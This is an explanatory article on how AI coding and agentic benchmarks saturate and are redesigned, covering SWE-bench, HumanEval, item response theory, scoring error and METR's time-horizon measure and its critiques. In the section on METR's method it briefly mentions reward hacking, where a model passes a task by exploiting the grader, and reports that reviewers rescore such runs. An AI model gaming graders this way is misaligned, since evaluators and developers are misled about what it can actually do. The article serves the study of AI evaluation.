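# The pace of AI progress in coding and agentic tasks, and how evaluations are redesigned to stay difficult

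## What a coding benchmark measures and how it saturates

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. In a coding benchmark, the tasks are pieces of software work, and a grading program usually checks the model's output. The usual score is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks or attempts that the grader accepts.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly on these benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of repairs to real open-source software, and the best model tested solved 1.96% of the tasks. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) covers 166 public runs, up to September 2026, on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 of those tasks. The best run solved 79.2%.

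A benchmark saturates when the strongest models score so close to its attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. Even large improvements then barely change the scores, and evaluators have to repair the benchmark, extend it or build a new one. Saturation can happen well below 100%, and the reasons are easiest to see by examining a single task.

### One repair task from start to finish

One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in source code into documentation. A user complained on GitHub, where the developers keep their code, that a Sphinx extension called napoleon mishandled the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The complaint, called an "issue" on GitHub, included a snippet of the suspect code and examples that reproduced the error.

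The model receives the issue text and the code from before the developers fixed it. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The model has to find the few lines that need to change, and the developers' own fixes changed 33 lines on average.

Jimenez and colleagues gave the Sphinx task to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained for this kind of work. SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The reference solution that comes with the task, which is the developers' own change, checks the setting first. Jimenez and colleagues then ran the hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the model does not see while working. One of them generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the correct text. SWE-Llama's version failed, so the task counted as unresolved,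 with no partial credit for finding the right function.

The developers also wrote the hidden tests. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that developers had accepted, that resolved an issue, that changed the project's test files, and that turned at least one test from failing to passing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a solution must pass two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch an edit that breaks something else.

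SWE-Llama received the relevant files and wrote its answer in one pass. Most later systems are agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a browser. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides those tools, runs the model's actions and returns the results. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built an early scaffold, SWE-agent, for SWE-bench (*SWE-agent*, 2024). At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and sends back the output. A search returns at most 50 hits, and opening a file shows up to 100 lines. An edit replaces a range of lines, and the scaffold discards it if it contains certain errors, such as broken syntax. On the Sphinx task, an agent of this type would search for the function, read it, change it, perhaps run the project's existing tests, and submit.

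Using GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench. The same model solved 1.31% when it answered in a single response from files picked by a search engine. On a 300-task subset, it solved 18% with SWE-agent's purpose-built tools and 11% with a plain terminal.

A pass rate therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. Their contributions are hard to separate because most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear in only one scaffold. In the 35 runs that do cross models with scaffolds, Bulut attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing, though the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. The scaffold can matter more in individual cases. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a gap of 29.8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, more than the gap between first and thirtieth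 place on the leaderboard.

### From single functions to open-ended work

Before SWE-bench, coding benchmarks used much smaller tasks. The standard programming test from 2021 was HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of its purpose. The model writes the body, and an average of 7.7 tests check it. The model doesn't have to search a repository or avoid breaking other code.

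Chen and colleagues graded each program by running it, because many different programs can do the same job and a correct one may not match the reference solution. They wrote new problems because their model, Codex, had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which contained solutions to older exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them.

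Outside programming, a task may have no code to test, so graders check the agent's effect on its environment instead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose grader checks the airline's database for a reservation rather than relying on the agent's statement that it booked one. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a whole desktop computer, scripts inspect the files, settings and databases that the agent leaves behind. Like hidden tests, these checks judge the result, and they can reject a valid solution that their designers didn't anticipate. In one flight-booking problem, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked it as a failure.

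### Why a test is informative only over a range of ability

The three examples that Chen and colleagues give from HumanEval show how widely difficulty can vary within one benchmark. Codex passed the first, which adds 1 to every number in a list, on 90% of attempts. It passed the second, which sums the odd numbers in even positions, on 17%, and the third, which undoes a simple scrambling of a text, on 0.5%.

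Educational testing has a standard way to put such results on one scale, item response theory, and evaluators of AI have borrowed it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that the model passes the task, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Plotted against ability, P forms an S-shaped curve. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, approaches 100% when ability is much higher, and approaches zero when ability is much lower. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is in the middle. Researchers can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them from a large table of passes and failures, such as the 83,000 results (166 runs times 500 tasks) in Bulut's analysis.

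How much does one result tell us about θ? That depends on two things. A small gain in ability should change the chance of passing noticeably, and the slope of the curve, aP(1−P), measures this. The result should also not be too noisy, and the variance of a pass-or-fail result is P(1−P). Statisticians define the information in the result as the squared slope divided by the variance, which comes to

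I = a²P(1−P).

With a = 1, a task that the model passes half the time carries 0.25 units of information, while one that it passes 95% of the time carries 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. An evaluator therefore needs about 5.3 times as many tasks at a 95% pass rate to estimate the model's ability equally precisely, and about 25 times as many at 99%. Tasks that the model rarely passes also carry little information. If the three HumanEval examples discriminate equally well, the problem with a 17% pass rate was about 28 times as informative about Codex as the one that it almost never solved.

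Near the top of a test, a model's score becomes more precise because nearly every task comes out the same way, but the estimate of its ability becomes less precise because the score rises little as ability increases. On tasks of equal difficulty, one unit of extra ability lifts a model from 50% to 73%, but lifts a model at 95% only to 98%. According to Anthropic, the company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its own short coding tests did not show the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

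Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so they provide information about models over a wider range of ability, but that range is still limited. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) estimated how much information benchmark questions provide at five levels of model ability and found that it collapses for a large share of the questions, especially at the lowest and highest levels. Some of that collapse is an artefact of treating each question's difficulty as exactly known, and the paper's proposed method largely avoids it.

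If only some tasks are informative about a given model, an evaluation can use just those. Hofmann and colleagues update their estimate of a model's ability after each answer, then pick the unused question that is most informative at that level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, this beat random selection with a fiftieth of the questions. Bulut reports that 25 tasks chosen this way reproduce the ability estimates from a full benchmark with a correlation of 0.98. But scores for the SWE-bench Verified runs range from 0.4% to 79.2%, and runs that far apart are easy to rank. Selecting tasks this way reduces the number that must be run, but it can't supply hard tasks that the benchmark lacks.

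### The error in a score

If we treat a benchmark's tasks as random draws from a larger pool of similar work, the score has a standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it for pass-or-fail tasks as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

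If we know only their total scores, two models that both score around 80% must differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Comparing results task by task can detect smaller gaps, because models tend to fail the same tasks. A gap of 3.5 points is enough if the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.2 points is enough if the correlation is 0.8.

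These figures are probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent and SWE-bench draws all of its tasks from 12 projects. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error on a reading-comprehension test. The effect on SWE-bench may well be smaller, since Bulut finds that the project explains only 7% of the variation in task difficulty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, such as HumanEval.

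*Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so any difference in their scores comes from the other 164. The analysis sorted the top entries into three tiers, or two after correcting for the number of comparisons, and did not support a finer ranking.

### Mastered, faulty or leaked

A stalled score could mean that the models have learned the job, but two other explanations are common, and which one is correct can't be determined from the score alone.

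Agents fail some benchmark tasks because the tasks are broken, meaning that their instructions or grader cause correct work to fail or incomplete work to pass. A clear example is a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the new code to print a particular warning, word for word, but the developers settled on that wording in a discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

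OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded every task that drew a serious objection from at least one of the three, 68.3% in total, and selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

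Broken tasks of this sort lower the highest possible score. If 50 of 500 tasks reject all correct work, the maximum is 90%, and a model that scores 80% has passed 400 of the 450 sound tasks, or 89%. The model is therefore further along the flat part of the curve than a score of 80% would normally put it. If the sound tasks were equally hard, the test would provide about 44 units of information about this model, compared with 80 for a flawless test with the same score.

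The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain. None of Bulut's 166 runs solved 27 of the tasks. If those 27 were the only broken tasks, the maximum would be 94.6%. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it on every one of many attempts, but some of the 27 may just be hard. The 51 tasks that none of the leading agents solved are a worse guide to the maximum, because lower-ranked runs apparently solved about two dozen of them (the 51 minus the 27 that no run solved).

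Graders can also be too lenient. A function in seaborn, a charting library, mishandled missing values in its inputs. The hidden test for the fix covers only the case where both inputs have missing values, so an incomplete fix passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the case, puts the resulting overestimate on SWE-bench Verified at 2.3%. Such errors inflate scores and partly mask the grading errors that lower them.

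Another problem is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because both the issues and the repairs are public. A leaked answer can even let a model pass a broken task. A model that had memorised the scikit-learn warning would pass where a competent programmer would fail. On a contaminated benchmark, a score can be a poor measure of ability even if it is still rising and not yet near the ceiling.

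New tasks of the same kind can help show whether models have mastered the work or memorised the answers. Models that have mastered it should do about as well on the new tasks, while models that have memorised answers should do worse on tasks created after their training. Jimenez and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found little difference for most models, but those models solved so few tasks that the check was weak. Faulty tasks can be found by reading the failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the errors fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The benchmark was close to mastered, though the first score had made it look hard.

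The explanations can also be true at the same time. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported both tests that reject correct solutions and signs that models had been exposed to the benchmark in training.

### How soon benchmarks saturate, and what delays it

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of saturation so far. It compares the top five scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks, including SWE-bench and HumanEval. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, it calls this stagnation, which better models may end.

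One study measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is indistinguishable from noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error under the study's formula is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

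By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. The raw figures show only a weak trend with age, but age and the number of tasks were the two most consistent predictors when the study considered all factors together. A benchmark's citation count made no clear difference after accounting for its age.

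I would not rely on the exact count. The formula replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so 500 tasks count as about 22, and the 1.8-point error from the previous example becomes 8.5 points. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

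The evidence on which design features slow saturation is uneven. Private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, although many evaluators regard them as the obvious protection, but the sample had only four private sets against 56 public ones. The finding that open-ended answers protect no better than multiple choice is firmer, because it compares 31 benchmarks of one kind with 28 of the other at similar ages. Multilingual benchmarks were no more durable than others once the study accounted for their being younger. Expert-written benchmarks took longer to saturate than others of comparable age, although age still makes that comparison less certain.

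Benchmarks with larger test sets also tended to be less saturated. Some of this results from how the index is calculated, since more tasks reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Still, a benchmark with more tasks can detect smaller differences between models.

A benchmark can saturate even when its questions are updated regularly. LiveBench replaces its questions over time to keep answers from leaking, yet it had an index of 0.99, with its top models bunched around 79%. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that also adds new problems, reached 0.77. New questions address memorisation, but scores stay bunched if those questions are no better matched to the strongest models than the old ones. *Coding Agents Have Converged* therefore proposes selecting new benchmark tasks by how much they add to the set of tasks on which the leading agents disagree.

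## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

A pass rate means little outside its own benchmark. Scores of 80% on HumanEval and 80% on SWE-bench Verified reflect very different abilities. When one test saturates and evaluators move to a harder one, they cannot directly join the two sets of scores into a single trend.

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same scale covers tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to days, so METR can use it to compare models released years apart.

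### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can grade. The original suite had 170. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take between one minute and 30 hours. In one of these, a person takes 56 minutes to work out a conversion rule from example files and write a script that applies it. The other seven were eight-hour machine-learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

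Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical long task as more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

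Skilled people then make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than it would have in an ordinary average. The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110.

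The models attempt the same tasks through a scaffold, which METR first adjusts on a separate set of practice tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR now runs six. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting the grader, and rescore those runs.

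For each model, METR then fits this curve to the results:

P = sigmoid(b(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the curve from item response theory, with the model's 50% horizon, h, in place of ability and the human time for the task, t, in place of difficulty. Difficulty is therefore measured by timing people rather than estimated from the models' passes and failures. The slope, b, sets how quickly the chance of success, P, falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

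METR chooses the h and b that make the observed results most likely. It also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Suppose a model has h = 120 minutes and b = 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the chance of success is sigmoid(0.6 × 2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above it, and the chance is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P reaches 0.8. At that length, the expression inside the sigmoid equals 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4), which puts the task 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings below 120 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes, compared with two hours at 50% reliability.

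Both figures are calculated from the same two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Kwa (2026) points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on the hardest tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. A suite of this size can't measure horizons at much higher reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with almost none broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

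### The result of March 2025

When METR first published the measure, in March 2025, the strongest model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of a little under an hour. A later revision of the paper added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. The latest models were above the long-run line, and a line fitted to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

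"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's own time estimates, and again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 70 days. That speed is doubtful because the estimates appear to understate how long the easiest tasks take, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

As another check, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves.

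The paper's review of failed runs gives some idea of what had improved. An early GPT-4 model got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in half of its failures. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

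A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length tends to pass some of them consistently and fail others consistently. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if human time were all that mattered and each run were independent, so tasks of equal length must differ in other ways that affect whether models succeed.

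A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. METR's tasks resemble the work of a new hire or freelancer more than that of someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of repairs to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. On that evidence, a two-hour horizon would correspond to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Some work is worth handing over only at 98% reliability or better, and Kwa warns that a doubled horizon does not mean twice as much automation.

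A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the task suite used to measure it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and scientific questions, and found broadly similar growth, though the data were noisier. But horizons on computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

It is debatable how much those other trends support the original one. A critic writing in Transformer objects that many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are annotators' guesses, and that AI companies tune their models for the same benchmarks. If so, the trends could agree because they share the same errors.

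The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that models struggle with some spatial puzzles that people solve easily, but quickly finish other tasks that would take people extremely long. Kwa mentions an unexplained result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes.

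### The people behind the scale

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks and supplied their own estimates.

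Expert estimates of human completion time make up a larger share of the 2026 suite, accounting for 29% of the times across its 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. They are most common for long tasks, which matter most for measuring current models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In a METR analysis, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) estimated how noisy the human times are. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry simulated adding more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.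 This correction lowered the standard curve's 50% horizon by 36% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time. The method is rough, and Barry couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect, making horizons look shorter. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that, but METR's average leaves the attempt out. Kwa defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, took the failures into account, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

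The same reanalysis shows that the horizons depend heavily on who counts as a skilled person. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of four hours could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and on a logarithmic chart the whole trend line moves up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error depends on the length of the task, and even a sizeable error of this kind has a limited effect over a long range of task lengths. For example, if METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but half what they should be for 16-hour tasks, a horizon that appears to have doubled 9.9 times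 over this range has really doubled 10.9 times, so the true doubling time is about 9% shorter than it appears.

An error in the measured task lengths distorts the trend more over a short period. A rise from 2 to 12 hours is 2.6 doublings, but if the 12 hours should be 6, it is only 1.6. Kwa passes on a similar concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longest tasks lack measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that the available data can't test. If METR's stronger participants took on the harder tasks, the recorded times would be too short mainly for those tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

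People's failures also matter for deciding how reliable a model should have to be. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human participants, and defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than they were. On that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This result depends heavily on the failed human attempts. If many of them failed for unrelated reasons, as Kwa says, the measure understates people's reliability and overstates the models' advantage.

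### Whether every doubling is an equal step

METR's formula treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks. They used the record of which models had passed each task to estimate how hard it was for AI. They related that difficulty to human time with a curve that could bend anywhere as long as it never fell.

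The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to some families of tasks and predicted the results on the others. Their estimates were better than the straight-line version's on all 12 accuracy measures. This was a demanding comparison because the straight-line version was a variant of METR's method that had outperformed the standard one on nearly all of those measures.

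Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly of the GPT-4 generation. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore changes estimates of progress around GPT-4 more than it changes the ranking of later models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of the suite.

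They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems a good record of general ability on these tasks, even though the labels in minutes are unreliable in the flat region.

This also helps answer an objection in *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). Using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, shash42 recovered much the same exponential trend and concluded that the method produces the trend almost automatically. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores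 rising at a roughly steady rate.

Both can be right. On a suite built this way, a horizon is largely the pass rate expressed in human time, and the conversion is useful only if human time predicts difficulty. It does so fairly well, explaining 83% of the variation in average success across all the original tasks. shash42 suspected that the tasks lasting under a minute accounted for this. A reader who reran the analysis without them found nearly the same slope, but human time then explained only 51% of the variation.

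### How the choice of curve changes the numbers

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Barry's analysis, published after the correction, found a related weakness that remains. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost always pass very short tasks, but even strong models sometimes fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the estimated 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.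 The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks used one slope for all models, whereas METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each model.

Using an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time has no deep justification either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, calls it a convenient form and compares it with a simple decay, in which the chance of success halves with each fixed increase in the time a human needs. With simple decay, the imaginary model with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes instead of 24. On the study's puzzles, the two approaches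 ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

### Few tasks, and tasks that developers can train towards

In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, but METR's data had only 14 tasks of that length, by shash42's count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests, and those failures lowered its fitted horizon to 59 minutes. With so few tasks, one or two more successes can raise a horizon considerably.

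METR accepts most of this. Kwa says that METR preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones, and that the small set was adequate at first but became a problem as models improved. METR later raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

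The choice of tasks affects the trend over time less than it affects the individual horizons. All the models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together and changes the slope little. This doesn't hold when one model is particularly good at one type of task.

shash42's other objection is that developers could train towards the test. The HCAST paper describes what its tasks are about, and a company could buy or generate similar exercises, perhaps without having METR's chart in mind at all. Cybersecurity and machine learning are skills that AI companies want to improve anyway.

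METR's best answer is to the concern about leaked tasks. It keeps about 85% of the suite private, and when Barry recalculated the 50% horizons without the public tasks, most changed by at most 5% to 10%. But the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, which are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on four of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at making programs faster or more accurate, which is what RE-Bench tests. If so, the score is legitimate, but a handful of tasks still added almost five hours to the horizon.

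Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise in the times humans took lowers the 12-hour estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is still just inside METR's 95% confidence interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally either.

Keeping tasks private does not stop a company from training on similar ones, and METR has no full solution to this. Companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they can use any task that a program can grade. Kwa concedes that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which is hard. If such training lengthened a model's time horizon, the model would still have improved at well-specified, gradable software work,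 but the longer horizon would be weaker evidence of improvement at other work.

This matters most for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. An error in the level of the horizons has little effect on such a forecast. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at the 2025 rate.

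Uncertainty about the future shape of the trend is harder to deal with. In 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's method gives a doubling time of about four months on newer data, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four reasonable models fit that data equally well and give very different forecasts.

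## Adding longer tasks when the suite runs out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly every task, the results give little evidence of where its success rate drops to 50%. METR has extended its suite twice to keep up, in January and November 2026.

### The first extension

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1) expanded the suite from 170 tasks in the original version (TH1) to 228. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST that had passed its quality checks since the first paper. It removed 15 old tasks and revised the instructions or human times of another 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

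Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. Under TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 4.4 times that estimate. Under TH1.1, its estimated horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate.

The new suite also changed how fast the horizon appeared to be growing:

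| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

For models since 2023, this means horizons grow 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. For models since 2024, annual growth rises from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

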